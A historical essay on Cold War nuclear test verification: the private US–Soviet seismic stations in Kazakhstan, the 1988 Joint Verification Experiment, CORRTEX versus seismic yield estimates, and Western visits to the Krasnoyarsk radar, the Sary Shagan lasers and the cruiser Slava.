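When the Soviets resumed testing on 26 February 1987, their government ordered the stations to shut down around each test. As Cochran described the procedure that April, a military official flew to each station a few days before a test, and the staff switched off the instruments and sealed them. The official came back the day after the test so that the staff could switch them on again. It was hard to get the American team back to each remote site, and the stations had been down about half the time since February.

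Soviet officials said the project was meant to verify a test ban and had never included measuring Soviet bombs. The NRDC could not credibly dispute this because it had signed the July memorandum.

Cochran pointed out that the stations were useful even though they had to be switched off during announced tests, because their main job was to catch secret ones. He added that the Soviets had never announced their tests before, whereas the order to switch off now gave the NRDC advance notice. If the stations recorded a nuclear explosion at the site at any other time, the Soviets would have to explain it.

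The shutdowns still left a serious gap. If the stations were off half the time and a government carried out secret tests on random dates, the stations would have a 50 percent chance of detecting any one test and about a 97 percent chance of detecting at least one of five. But the Soviet government chose when to close the stations, so it could have fired a small secret device during each shutdown without the stations detecting any of them.

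Instruments in other countries covered part of this gap. In July 1985 an array in Norway had clearly recorded a quarter-kiloton explosion at the Kazakh site from 3,800 kilometres away. The remaining gap was very small or muffled tests, which the nearby stations were best at detecting.

In June 1987 the NRDC and the Academy agreed, as a partial solution, to set up five stations more than 1,000 kilometres from the test site that could keep recording during Soviet tests. They planned to move the three existing stations and add two, but after the September explosions the Soviets became interested in keeping the old ones as well. The Soviets were evidently more comfortable with foreign instruments at a distance, although distant stations could record enough to estimate the size of a Soviet bomb.

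### How big the Soviet tests were

The Kazakh stations could help to settle the argument over the 150-kiloton limit even without recording any Soviet tests. The argument was largely about the correction for the rock under the Soviet site, which analysts added to the usual formula linking magnitude (*M*) and yield (*Y*):

*M* = *a* + *b* log *Y* + *c*

The correction, *c*, is zero for Nevada and about 0.35 for Kazakhstan, while *a* and *b* are constants based mostly on Nevada tests. If an explosion at each site produces the same magnitude, *a* cancels out:

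*Y* (Kazakhstan) = *Y* (Nevada) × 10^(−0.35/*b*)

The American government kept its values of *a* and *b* secret. But a published formula for another type of wave at the Nevada site, *M* = 3.943 + 1.124 log *Y* − 0.0829 (log *Y*)², has a slope of about 0.76 near 150 kilotons. If *b* is roughly the same for P waves, the Kazakh explosion is only about 35 percent as big as the Nevada one:

- A magnitude that means 150 kilotons in Nevada means about 52 kilotons in Kazakhstan.
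- A magnitude that means 430 kilotons in Nevada means about 150 kilotons in Kazakhstan.

An analyst who ignored the rock would therefore accuse the Soviets of tests nearly three times the legal limit when they were keeping to it. The government did correct for the rock, and had raised its correction several times on the advice of scientific panels. The remaining disagreement was over small differences in *c*, but with a correction of 0.25 instead of 0.35, a legal test of 150 kilotons would appear to be about 203.

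The seismologist Lynn Sykes and his colleagues used 0.35 to estimate the yields of the six largest Kazakh explosions between 1976 and 1986. From P waves alone, they got 140 to 176 kilotons, with an average of about 153. The estimates above the 150-kiloton limit are weak evidence of cheating. If a country tests right up to the limit, random errors will put about half of the estimates slightly over it, and the same method put about as many American tests over the limit as Soviet ones.

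Cochran explained how the new stations could improve the correction. A P wave loses as much strength travelling from Nevada to Kazakhstan as it does going the other way. The American government knew the yields of its own tests, so it could compare their signals at the Kazakh stations with those at well-calibrated stations elsewhere to find how much strength the waves had lost on the way. Analysts could apply the result to Soviet tests recorded in Nevada. The project could therefore have been useful to the American government, which was obstructing it. Cochran said the first data were consistent with the Soviets keeping to the limit.

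Amramina and Pilipenko, who draw on interviews with the seismologists, concede that the project near Semipalatinsk mostly confirmed what specialists already knew, including the difference between the two test sites. They think it was valuable because it showed politicians and the public what seismology could do. Soviet readers would have benefited from this education too, since censors had been cutting articles about alleged Soviet violations out of Western journals before the journals reached libraries, including articles arguing that the Soviets were innocent.

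### A divided reception in Washington

Parts of the American government helped. Before going to Moscow in May, Cochran and DeWind briefed John Whitehead, the deputy secretary of state, and Paul Nitze, a veteran arms negotiator. Whitehead sent DeWind a short letter asking him to keep American policy in mind. Whitehead did not tell him to stay at home, so the two men took the letter as permission to go. The Commerce Department quickly approved the export of the instruments, and the NRDC reported "quiet encouragement and assistance" from elsewhere in the executive branch.

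The Pentagon was less pleased, and Richard Perle, the assistant secretary of defense, criticised the project in public. Paine remembers Perle angrily asking him during a break in a hearing whether there were really "American scientists running around the Soviet Union" without his knowledge, and telling him there were.

The Reagan administration could not easily stop Americans from working in Kazakhstan, but it could keep Soviet scientists out of Nevada. In September 1986 the NRDC invited five Soviet seismologists to help choose sites for the American stations. Officials did not act on the seismologists' visas until after their departure date had passed. They then said the seismologists could see the sites only if they also watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of the CORRTEX measuring system, which Reagan had been asking Moscow to send experts to see.

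The Soviets refused, and Cochran protested that the administration had invited the wrong people. It "might as well have invited the Kirov Ballet", he said, according to Associated Press' *Soviet Experts to Visit U.S. in A-Test Monitoring Effort*. State Department spokesman Charles Redman answered that nuclear testing was an issue for governments to resolve with each other, and that the seismologists could have visited the sites if they had come as official representatives. The seismologists came for a week in November and picked the locations from slides, maps and rock samples in a room in La Jolla, California.

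Redman had a point, since the Soviet seismologists worked for a state institute and their government decided what they could attend. They were private visitors only in a limited sense. But the proposed sites were about 70 miles from the Nevada test site, and the conditions did nothing to protect American secrets, since they required the visitors to go to the test site. The administration was using the visas to push its own proposal for measuring tests. It imposed the same conditions in early 1987, when the NRDC invited three Soviet seismologists to work in the United States for two months, so American scientists had to set up temporary instruments around the Nevada site without them.

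Velikhov told Spencer that he solved the problem through Charles Wick, the head of the US Information Agency, who was visiting Moscow. He told Wick he was surprised that a president who believed in private initiative would block it. Wick suggested writing to Reagan and delivered the letter himself, and permission was then granted. Cochran recalls only that the obstacles eventually cleared. According to Amramina and Pilipenko, the full Nevada network started up in early 1988, about a year and a half after the first Kazakh station. During that time, American seismologists had more freedom to work near the Soviet test site than Soviet seismologists had near the American one, which Cochran called appalling.

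### The House vote of August 1986

The project had its greatest political success in the House of Representatives. On 8 August 1986, a month after the first station opened, the House voted to stop funding nuclear tests of one kiloton or more for one year from 1 January 1987, as long as the Soviets held back too. According to the NRDC, this was the first binding moratorium on nuclear testing that the House had adopted.

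Paine had worked on the measure for Representative Edward Markey of Massachusetts. In his oral history at Columbia University, he describes setting up a display about the seismic stations for members to see as they crossed the lobby on their way to vote. He wanted them to know that American and Soviet scientists had already done what was supposedly impossible. The NRDC believed the stations had won over several important moderates, including Les Aspin of Wisconsin, by suggesting that the Soviets had changed their minds about verification.

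Paine and the NRDC had a motive to credit their own project, and the House had already voted for test ban talks in February, before any agreement in Moscow. But a ban on spending was a much bigger step than a request for talks, and Paine says that even supporters of a test ban had given it no chance. The stations probably did make a difference, because House members were impressed that the Soviets had let the Americans in. The data can't have swayed them, since the stations had only portable instruments and a few weeks of recordings.

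House and Senate negotiators dropped the measure just before Reagan met Gorbachev in Iceland that October. Congress did not force a halt to American testing until 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. Von Hippel and colleagues acknowledge that it took six years to find enough support in the Senate. One chamber of Congress took the scientists' evidence seriously, but Reagan was free to disregard it.

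### Whether the scientists served Soviet publicity

Critics could say, with a fair amount of evidence, that the NRDC had lent its reputation to a Soviet campaign against American testing. Cochran acknowledges that Velikhov was using the Americans to promote glasnost, Gorbachev's policy of openness, and that the political content of the NRDC's proposal was part of its appeal. In July 1986 Velikhov brought an international group of scientists to meet Gorbachev, and von Hippel gave a talk about detecting the signal of a small test hidden by an earthquake. *Pravda* put the meeting on its front page the next day.

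The NRDC was not neutral either. The project's first aim was to show that verification was no obstacle to a test ban, so the organisers had decided what they expected to find. The NRDC also briefed members of Congress, sent speakers to universities and arranged media tours.

The NRDC replied that it was an "honest broker" trying to stimulate an agreement, and that it would gladly hand the project over to the American government. The instruments were a better defence, because a government planning to cheat would take a big risk by inviting American seismologists to set up equipment around its test site. They could record a secret explosion and tell the world. The Soviets got good publicity from the stations only as long as they kept their promise.

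The objection is more convincing about what the stations could not show. They started work eleven months into the moratorium, so they recorded no data on the earlier part of it. The Soviet government could switch them off, and later did. During the remaining months, their data helped to address a suspicion, which von Hippel attributes to administration officials, that the Soviets were secretly carrying out small tests in Kazakhstan. The data had no bearing on the White House's argument that the United States needed to test regardless of what the Soviets did.

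## Whether the 1986 stations led to official verification

In 1988 the American and Soviet governments measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites for the first time. By then, American seismologists had been working in Kazakhstan for two years on a private project. If outsiders can help make official verification possible, this case should show it, because the official measurements followed private work on the same subject in the same region. The other explanations imply that the governments would have started official measurements anyway once their leaders wanted an agreement. They probably would have, although the treaty included part of the private project.

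### From Geneva to the Senate

The official talks started slowly. In mid-September 1987, Secretary of State George Shultz and the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, agreed to resume negotiations on nuclear testing after a seven-year gap, according to the Los Angeles Times (1987). Negotiators would first rework the Threshold Test Ban Treaty and its companion treaty on peaceful explosions, neither of which the Senate had approved. Robert Barker, an assistant secretary of defense, and the Soviet diplomat Igor Palenykh led a two-week round that November.

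Both ministers liked the idea of a joint experiment, but Washington wanted to use CORRTEX, the cable system that Reagan had invited Soviet scientists to see in 1986, and Moscow wanted seismometers. On 9 December, during Gorbachev's summit with Reagan in Washington, they signed a statement that allowed either method. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests* reported that Moscow had dropped its earlier objection that CORRTEX would bring American technicians close enough to spy on its nuclear secrets.

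The ministers signed the full agreement on the Joint Verification Experiment in Moscow on 30 May 1988. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough*, it provided for one explosion in each country, with both teams and their instruments on site. The Nevada test, code-named Kearsarge, took place on 17 August and the Semipalatinsk test on 14 September. Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush signed new verification protocols on 1 June 1990. The Senate approved the two treaties by 98 votes to 0 on 25 September, and they came into force on 11 December.

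Relations were still frosty when this began. In the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with Troy Wade* (2007), Wade, a senior Energy Department official, describes the first Soviet delegation's arrival in Las Vegas in January 1988. Palenykh, who had been travelling for more than 24 hours, told the press, in effect, that the Soviets did not really want to be there and did not trust the United States. American seismologists had spent eighteen months in Kazakhstan by then, but this had evidently not made Soviet officials very trusting.

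CORRTEX required an extra, absolutely straight hole beside the one for the Soviet bomb. The Soviets said they couldn't drill a straight hole, and when the Americans told them to try anyway, they failed. The Americans then offered to drill it themselves, and Moscow agreed, though Wade had expected it to refuse. He recalled that about five C-5 transport aircraft carried the drilling equipment to Kazakhstan and that the hole cost about $12 million.

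### What the cable and the seismometers showed

The hole had to be straight because CORRTEX yield estimates are very sensitive to the distance between the cable and the bomb. The cable hangs about ten metres away, and the yield depends roughly on the cube of the distance the shock wave has covered at a given moment. An error of one metre in ten therefore becomes an error of about a third in the yield (1.1³ ≈ 1.33), or about 50 kilotons for a 150-kiloton test.

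Scientists also have to choose which few milliseconds of data to use. Van der Vink and Paine's 1993 article *The Politics of Verification* (not the SIPRI chapter of the same title) gives the example of Piledriver, a 62-kiloton American test in granite. A 4.5-millisecond window produces an average estimate of 110 kilotons, while a 3.7-millisecond window produces 60. Scientists need experience with similar rock to know which window to trust.

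The Reagan administration said that CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3, compared with a factor of 2 for seismology. But the figure for seismology assumed that analysts used only one kind of wave, from a site they had never calibrated. If they combine several independent kinds of wave, the random errors partly cancel out. For *Z* methods that each have an uncertainty factor of *K*, the combined factor is

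*F* = *K*^(1/√*Z*)

Combining three methods that each have an uncertainty factor of 2 reduces the factor to about 1.5, but it does not remove the constant error from misjudging the rock. To correct that error, analysts need explosions of known yield at the same site. The joint experiment gave the American government an on-site measurement of one Soviet test, and the Soviets also provided the yields of five earlier tests.

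The Nevada result was awkward for supporters of CORRTEX. The *Washington Post* reported that the system had measured 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the treaty limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismometers had measured 140, the planned yield. The chief American negotiator, Paul Robinson, said the test was clearly under the limit, but Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team, said in 2005 that the yield had been 180 kilotons. If the yield was 140, CORRTEX was up to 16 percent too high, and if it was 180, the seismic estimate was 22 percent too low. Both methods were within a factor of 1.3 of the yield in either case, and a single test cannot show which is better.

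Outside scientists had little data because Washington kept the results of the joint experiment secret. Cochran (1990) complained in *Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of the Verification Protocols* that the Soviets did not object to publishing them. Seismologists turned to four older Soviet tests whose yields had appeared in a Soviet journal. They compared those yields with the strength of Lg waves, which travel through the earth's crust, recorded at an array in Norway. All four seismic estimates were within 30 percent of the published yields. Four tests are a tiny sample, but the result fits a 1988 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which concluded that CORRTEX would not be significantly better than well-calibrated seismology.

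The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, which had access to the secret data, was more favourable to CORRTEX. In *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test-Ban Treaty* (1990), it called on-site measurement generally more accurate and thought seismic stations inside the Soviet Union might add little. It also reported that calibration and better methods had lowered American estimates of past Soviet yields. It ruled out any major Soviet violation of the 150-kiloton limit but accepted that there could have been a few slight ones.

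### The case for the seismologists

In Arms Control Wonk's *Joint Verification Experiments*, arms control analyst Michael Krepon argues that the Reagan administration could not stay uninvolved once it had a chance to resolve its own doubts about Soviet compliance, and that the NRDC project "prompted" the governments' joint experiments. Participants in the project add that it broke a Soviet taboo on foreign access and made it harder for Washington to refuse.

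The best evidence for this view is in the treaty's 1990 protocol, which named three Soviet stations that would supply the United States with seismic data, at Arti, Obninsk and Novosibirsk. By Cochran's account, the stations at Arti and Obninsk came from the private network. The NRDC and the Soviet Academy had begun their planned move to more distant stations in 1988. That April, a programme run by American universities and the US Geological Survey had taken over the American side of the work, with government money.

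There is less evidence that the project made it politically harder for Washington to refuse. In July 1987 members of Congress proposed that the Geological Survey install 12 stations in the Soviet Union, and the Soviets seemed willing. The White House rejected the idea, even though the first private station had been open for a year by then. Barker meanwhile complained to the Senate that seismologists had "no hard data" on Soviet explosions.

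The seismologists and other campaigners for a test ban may have unintentionally helped bring about the joint experiment by creating pressure that some officials wanted to deflect. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior Pentagon post, wrote in September 1988 that some officials liked CORRTEX because it was useless for verifying a complete ban. The more time everyone spent on it, he explained, "the easier it will be to stave off demands" for one. Gaffney opposed a test ban himself, so he was not trying to discredit these officials. White House staff gave *Scientific American* a similar explanation.

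### The case that governments would have acted anyway

Reagan's public invitation to see CORRTEX came ten weeks before the NRDC signed its agreement in Moscow. Wade traces the idea of measuring a rival's explosions on site to the 1976 treaty on peaceful explosions. The Americans planned to send two sets of instruments to any Soviet explosion they monitored under that treaty. The Soviets could take both sets apart and choose which one the Americans would use.

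The Soviet taboo was also weaker than the seismologists' supporters suggest. During talks on a complete test ban in 1979, the United States proposed putting an American seismic station at Obninsk, and the Soviets accepted a few months later. According to Van der Vink and Paine, the Americans then backed out because of the export controls they had imposed after the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan. Still, agreeing to a station is easier than letting foreigners bring in 20 tons of equipment.

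The talks on medium-range missiles led to inspections separately from the 1986 stations. In March 1987 American negotiators proposed inspections at "any time and place" and were surprised when the Soviets agreed, according to the National Security Archive (2019). In April Gorbachev offered Shultz more thorough checks than Washington was prepared for. The two governments signed the INF Treaty that December and then sent inspectors to watch each other destroy missiles. Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* shows an American and a Soviet officer signing the inspection report after the Soviets eliminated the last of 654 SS-20 missiles in May 1991.

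The seismologists had arrived in Kazakhstan eight months before the March proposal, so their example could have made Soviet leaders more comfortable with foreign visitors, although the missile negotiators needed inspectors whether or not anyone was monitoring nuclear tests. The records contain a different link between nuclear testing and the missile talks. On 25 February 1987 Alexander Yakovlev, an adviser to Gorbachev, urged him to stop making a missile treaty depend on limits to American missile defences. He argued partly that the Soviet Union was about to resume nuclear testing, which would hurt its image in Europe, and that a big new offer would make up for the damage.

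A later project by the same people did not have the same success. In July 1989 Cochran and Velikhov arranged for scientists to check for a nuclear weapon aboard the *Slava*, a Soviet warship in the Black Sea, to show that inspectors could verify limits on nuclear cruise missiles at sea. The United States had a large advantage in these missiles and had already turned down a Soviet proposal for an official experiment of this kind. "We said we're not interested," a State Department official told reporters in March 1988. The scientists' demonstration did not make the administration want limits.

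### Timing, reasons and method

The two accounts lead to different expectations about how official verification came about.

| | If the stations caused it | If governments would have acted anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Talks start soon after July 1986 | Talks start when wider relations improve |
| Officials' reasons | The stations, or the pressure they created | The treaties and relations between the governments |
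| Method | Seismometers | CORRTEX, which Washington had already proposed |

The decision to hold talks came fourteen months after the first station opened. In that time the Soviets accepted missile inspections. Their moratorium also ended, which made it less awkward for Gorbachev to send experts to an American test. In *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, Ifft, one of the American negotiators in 1974, describes a bargain between Reagan and Gorbachev. Gorbachev was pressing for a complete ban. Reagan offered to negotiate step by step towards "ultimately ending nuclear testing" if they first solved the verification problems in the old treaties, and Gorbachev agreed. The timing fits this bargain better than it fits the stations, though the stations may have had a slow effect.

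In November 1990, a Soviet foreign ministry official told Paine that after the moratorium failed, Soviet policy on a test ban came to depend on a desire "not to offend" the Reagan and Bush administrations, because Moscow wanted agreements on long-range nuclear weapons and conventional forces. Paine had promoted the stations in Congress and later joined the NRDC, so he had no reason to prefer this explanation. American officials talked publicly about accuracy. Gaffney's explanation allows the seismologists a larger role, since they had strengthened the demand for a ban that officials hoped to delay.

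The 1990 protocol was a compromise on method, giving equal weight to CORRTEX and seismology. The seismic part need not have come from the NRDC, because both governments had already planned to rely on seismometers when they signed the original treaty in 1974. However, the private project explains why Arti and Obninsk had working stations that the protocol could name. The seismologists probably had more influence on where the treaty's instruments were placed than on whether the governments measured each other's tests.

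### A verified limit and a halt to testing

The 1990 protocol lets each country inspect the site of any test that the other expects to exceed 35 kilotons. Above 50 kilotons, it can also use CORRTEX or seismic stations in the other country. The Senate committee thought the Soviets could still test slightly above 150 kilotons without the United States being certain they had. But they would have to spend years and hundreds of millions of dollars digging a cavity to hide a 300-kiloton test, and they might still get caught.

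The United States never used these rights at a Soviet test, because the last one took place on 24 October 1990, seven weeks before the treaty came into force. The Soviets monitored two American tests before American testing also stopped.

Verification did not bring about the halt in American testing. The Bush administration told the Senate in 1990 that it would not consider further limits until the new arrangements had been working for an unspecified period. Gorbachev announced another one-year moratorium in October 1991, which Boris Yeltsin continued in Russia, and France joined in April 1992. In July Bush tried to prevent Congress from imposing a halt by limiting the United States to six tests a year. But Congress passed one that autumn, and he signed it very reluctantly. Von Hippel (2019), in *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing*, explains that the law stopped tests for nine months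 and then allowed up to 15 for specific purposes. All testing had to end by 30 September 1996 if other countries had stopped.

The weapons laboratories and Britain asked for all 15 tests in the spring of 1993. Hazel O'Leary, President Bill Clinton's energy secretary, called a meeting to question them. Von Hippel, who attended, recalls one laboratory director saying, in effect, that the laboratories could accept a halt if they got as much money for not testing as they had for testing. O'Leary decided the tests were unnecessary, and Clinton extended the halt that July. This supports the view that the wish to test had been a bigger obstacle than doubts about Soviet cheating, since the laboratories accepted the halt once they had another way to maintain the weapons and the money to pay for it.

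Doubts about verification persisted, however. Clinton signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999, and some opponents argued that nobody could verify it. The American halt in testing had lasted more than 30 years when President Donald Trump called for new tests in autumn 2025, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025).

### Records that could settle the question

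Historians still need to explain why Moscow dropped its objection to CORRTEX in 1987 and why Washington agreed to talks that September. The most useful Soviet records would be those of the Politburo and the foreign and defence ministries from April to December 1987. The case that the seismologists influenced Moscow would be much stronger if generals argued that the Kazakh stations had done no harm, and weaker if they pointed only to the missile inspections they had already accepted.

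On the American side, the National Security Archive has published State Department briefing papers from August 1987, about a month before the ministers agreed to talks. One of the papers is on nuclear testing. The papers of Robert Linhard, at the Reagan Library, include at least 96 items from a restricted White House series on arms talks in 1987 and 1988. If a memo in his papers recommended a joint experiment as an answer to the NRDC or to Congress, it would support Krepon. The Nuclear Testing Archive holds documents on the experiment, such as a fact sheet on the airlift, but these are more likely to show how the teams worked than why their governments sent them.

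## Whether showing one site settles doubts about the others

In the joint experiment of 1988, both governments knew which two explosions they were measuring. Officials usually also worry about what a rival is doing at places it hasn't offered to show, and the host normally picks what visitors see. Between 1987 and 1991 the Soviet Union let Western visitors into a radar station, a laser station, a nuclear-armed ship and several biological institutes. The visitors learned a good deal, but the officials who had doubted Moscow rarely became less suspicious. They had good reason to stay suspicious about the radar and the biological institutes.

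| Visit | The doubt | What visitors could check | Official response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar, 1987 | Is it part of a missile defence? | Construction and antenna | Washington still wanted it torn down |
| Sary Shagan lasers, 1989 | Can they damage satellites? | Lasers, mirrors and power supply | The Pentagon kept its estimate |
| Cruiser *Slava*, 1989 | Can inspectors find nuclear missiles at sea? | Radiation from one warhead | Washington still opposed limits |
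| Biological institutes, 1991 | Is there a weapons programme? | Equipment, and answers from staff | Britain and the United States grew more suspicious |

### A radar in the wrong place

In July 1983 American analysts spotted a huge unfinished radar on satellite pictures of Siberia, north of Krasnoyarsk. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards. A radar deep inside could also direct interceptors against incoming warheads, which is known as battle management. The Krasnoyarsk radar stood about 750 kilometres from the nearest border and faced across Soviet territory. The Reagan administration said it was for battle management, while Moscow said it was for tracking satellites. The treaty allowed satellite-tracking radars anywhere.

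In September 1987 three Democratic congressmen, four aides and two scientists spent four hours at a Soviet radar site, with wide but not unlimited access. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987), they took about 1,000 photographs and brought home samples of the concrete, which did not impress them.

In *A visit to Krasnoyarsk*, published in The Christian Science Monitor, Congressman Jim Moody compared each explanation for the radar with what he had seen at the site. The building lacked the protection against nuclear blast that a battle-management radar would need, and the radar's frequency was wrong for both battle management and satellite tracking. The antenna also pointed in a poor direction for tracking satellites. The location suited early warning best, although Moody thought an early-warning radar should also have had blast protection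 and its own power supply.

The visitors could judge the frequency of a radar that had never been switched on because engineers usually space the elements of such an antenna about half a wavelength apart. As von Hippel and colleagues explain, the spacing showed that the wavelength was too long for battle management. A longer wavelength makes a wider beam, and the width of the beam at a given distance is roughly

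width ≈ distance × wavelength / antenna size

Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, gives radars of the Krasnoyarsk type a wavelength of 1.5 to 2 metres and a receiver 80 metres across, so the beam would be about 20 kilometres wide at a distance of 1,000 kilometres. He gives the battle-management radar near Moscow a wavelength of about one centimetre and a receiver 16 metres across, so its beam would be about 600 metres wide at the same distance. Radars can locate a target to within less than the beam's width, but the Krasnoyarsk design would still have been a poor choice for guiding interceptors.

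American intelligence had reached the same conclusion without a visit. The National Photographic Interpretation Center judged the radar to be for early warning in *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984), a secret report based on satellite pictures. The radar's antennas would lean back at 20 degrees, like those of other Soviet early-warning radars, whereas the battle-management radars near Moscow leaned at 25. By 1986 CIA officials were saying publicly that the radar could give early warning, according to The New York Times' *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (1986). But one of them added that its data could "feed an ABM system". A tour of the radar could not settle whether its data could be used that way, because that depended on what interceptors the Soviets might build elsewhere.

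The radar's location could also be seen without a tour. The delegation announced that the radar did not violate the treaty "at this time", and Moody wrote that it might become a "technical violation" once it was working. The State Department called the visit "a small but welcome step" but still considered the radar illegal. The department was right about the violation, and the visitors were right about the radar's purpose. Cochran, who was on the tour, later made both points in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Laser Facility Seen As No Threat* (1989), calling the radar "not a threat, although it is a violation".

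Some Soviet officials had known this before the visit. Katayev (1986), an arms control specialist on the Central Committee staff, wrote in an internal December note that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty because it faced inwards. Two months after the tour, six senior officials still treated the radar as something to trade. Their *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty* (Zaikov, Chebrikov and colleagues, 1987) suggested pausing work on it if the United States did the same at a radar in Britain and, as a last resort, dismantling the equipment if both countries promised to stay in the treaty for ten years.

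One of the six, Foreign Minister Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament in October 1989 that the radar, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", had openly violated the treaty. He said it had taken the leaders some time to learn "the whole truth", and implied that the military had misled them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). That may be true, since Katayev's note doesn't show that ministers read it. Either way, Moscow had opened the building to visitors two years before it admitted the violation.

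In between, the Soviets suggested informally that experts from both countries run the radar together. Washington refused because the Soviets could throw the Americans out and use the radar as they liked, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Suggest U.S. Role at Key Radar Station*. The objection applies to most visits, since the owner can change a building after the visitors leave. Demolition is much harder to reverse, and satellites can observe it.

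### Weak lasers at Sary Shagan

The doubt about Sary Shagan, a missile defence test site in Kazakhstan, was easier to examine on the spot. In 1985 the Pentagon published a drawing of a building there with a powerful beam shining from its roof, and said the site's lasers could already be used against satellites. Ten Americans visited the site on 8 July 1989. Von Hippel, one of them, described the trip in a report printed with Velikhov's *Science and Scientists for a Nuclear-Weapon-Free World*. The group had about three hours and no laser experts, because final permission came only after it had reached the Soviet Union.

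The visitors had expected something like the two-megawatt laser that the United States had built in New Mexico. According to *Sary Shagan and Kyshtym* (Cochran, Paine and von Hippel, 1989), they found 19 five-watt ruby lasers and a 20-kilowatt carbon dioxide laser that lost at least 90 percent of its power on the way to the outside mirror.

Even the full 20 kilowatts would have been harmless. A beam of that wavelength (10.6 millionths of a metre) that starts out 30 centimetres wide spreads to at least 40 metres after travelling 500 kilometres. It would then deliver about 14 watts per square metre, around 1 percent of the sunlight that falls on a satellite.

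The Soviets had told the visitors how powerful the lasers were, and could have lied or hidden a bigger one in another room. The visitors had two ways to check:

- **The mirror.** Any hidden laser would have had to send its beam to the roof by way of one gold-plated mirror, 30 centimetres across. Polished gold reflects about 99 percent of such light, so a two-megawatt beam would leave 20 kilowatts of heat in the mirror. It had no cooling and stood open to dust, which would burn holes in the coating.
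- **The power supply.** The whole complex had five megawatts of electricity. If a larger laser were as inefficient as the one on show, it could produce at most 250 kilowatts of steady light. This argument is weaker, because a chemical laser like the American one gets its energy from its fuel.

American intelligence used the visitors' photographs to confirm that this was the building in the Pentagon's drawing. The Pentagon's spokesman still said that the lasers could significantly damage a satellite and that the visitors' videotape "just confirms what we have been saying for four years", according to the Los Angeles Times (1989). He gave no calculation to support the claim about satellites, and it seems unlikely that any would.

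There were better reasons to remain suspicious. CIA analysts told the group on its return that there might be a second laser laboratory, a "facility B", elsewhere at Sary Shagan. They were also curious about a site in the mountains near Dushanbe, by the Afghan border. The Soviets would not discuss their other laser research or show it to the Americans. Benford (2014), in *Russia and the US in the Cold War arms race*, added that the Soviets had two years between the first proposal and the visit, enough time to remove anything embarrassing. The mirror is some evidence against this, but they could have replaced that too.

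The visitors showed that the Pentagon was wrong about one building, but they could say much less about whether the Soviet Union had a powerful anti-satellite laser.

### How much a visit that finds nothing should count

Bayes' rule also shows how far a government should relax after a visit that turns up nothing. If *h* is its belief beforehand that a secret programme exists somewhere, and *q* is the chance that the visit would have exposed the programme if it did exist, then

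new belief = *h*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *hq*)

Suppose the government thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the programme exists, and the visitors find no sign of it (the numbers are invented). If the visit had a 90 percent chance of exposing the programme, the government's estimate should fall to about 9 percent. If the visit had only a 5 percent chance, because the programme could be at any of 20 places and the visitors saw one, the estimate should fall to about 49 percent. If the host chose the place knowing that it was clean, the chance of exposure, *q*, is zero and the estimate should not change.

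This explains why officials could accept what visitors had seen and still disagree with their conclusions. It also shows why the radar was a better subject for a visit than the lasers. A radar of that kind has a receiver 86 metres high and takes years to build, and American satellites had already found five of them. The Soviets could not have kept a spare one secret for long, but they could have hidden another laser in a shed.

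An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (1989) made a related complaint about the treaty on medium-range missiles, arguing that Moscow had learned to accept inspections that "appeared intrusive but were, in fact, of little value" against a determined cheat. A visitor who can choose the place at short notice has a much higher *q*, because the host has to keep every possible site clean rather than just one.

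Cochran told a Soviet reporter that his group would not have needed to visit if the Soviets had published the kind of data the United States did. Published budgets and test results are useful because they cover many sites, and outsiders can look for contradictions between them.

### One warhead on the *Slava*

The United States refused to limit nuclear cruise missiles at sea, arguing that nobody could verify a limit because a country could make, store and deploy such small missiles unnoticed. The scientists who boarded the *Slava* on 5 July 1989 could test only part of this argument, by measuring how well detectors picked up a nuclear missile on a ship.

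The Americans put a germanium detector on the launch tube, and in about 20 minutes it recorded gamma rays from uranium-235 and plutonium-239 through eight centimetres of steel (von Hippel, *Arms Control Physics*). Fetter, Cochran and colleagues (1990) estimated in *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead* that the detector could have identified both isotopes from four metres away without revealing design details. Inspectors could therefore have confirmed that a warhead was there without much of the usual trade-off between transparency and security.

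A Soviet helicopter carrying a neutron detector did even better, detecting the warhead from as far as 70 metres. The signal at that distance was about one neutron a second. Because neutrons spread out in all directions and the air absorbs some of them, the detector would catch fewer than one every four seconds at 140 metres. Another Soviet team sailed past with a large array of gamma-ray detectors and found nothing.

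The helicopter result surprised even some Soviet experts. In December 1987 Gorbachev said the Soviet Union could detect nuclear weapons on ships without boarding them, but two months later a committee of Soviet scientists reported that it could find no technical basis for his claim. Von Hippel and colleagues write that Soviet physicists later revealed that the helicopter system had already flown over American nuclear-armed ships.

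But the missile was in an unshielded launcher above the deck. It also contained uranium that the Soviets had recycled from reactors, and a trace isotope in this uranium gives off unusually penetrating gamma rays. Another country's missile, deep inside a submarine, might have been much harder to find. The test also did not answer the American objection about missiles in factories and warehouses, because inspectors in a helicopter can search only the ships they know about.

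The same problem came up when scientists proposed that the two countries watch each other take warheads apart. In a study, the US Department of Energy did not dispute the method but doubted it was worth much when nobody knew how many warheads the Soviets had. Inspectors might watch the destruction of 1,000 warheads without learning whether 10,000 or 20,000 were left.

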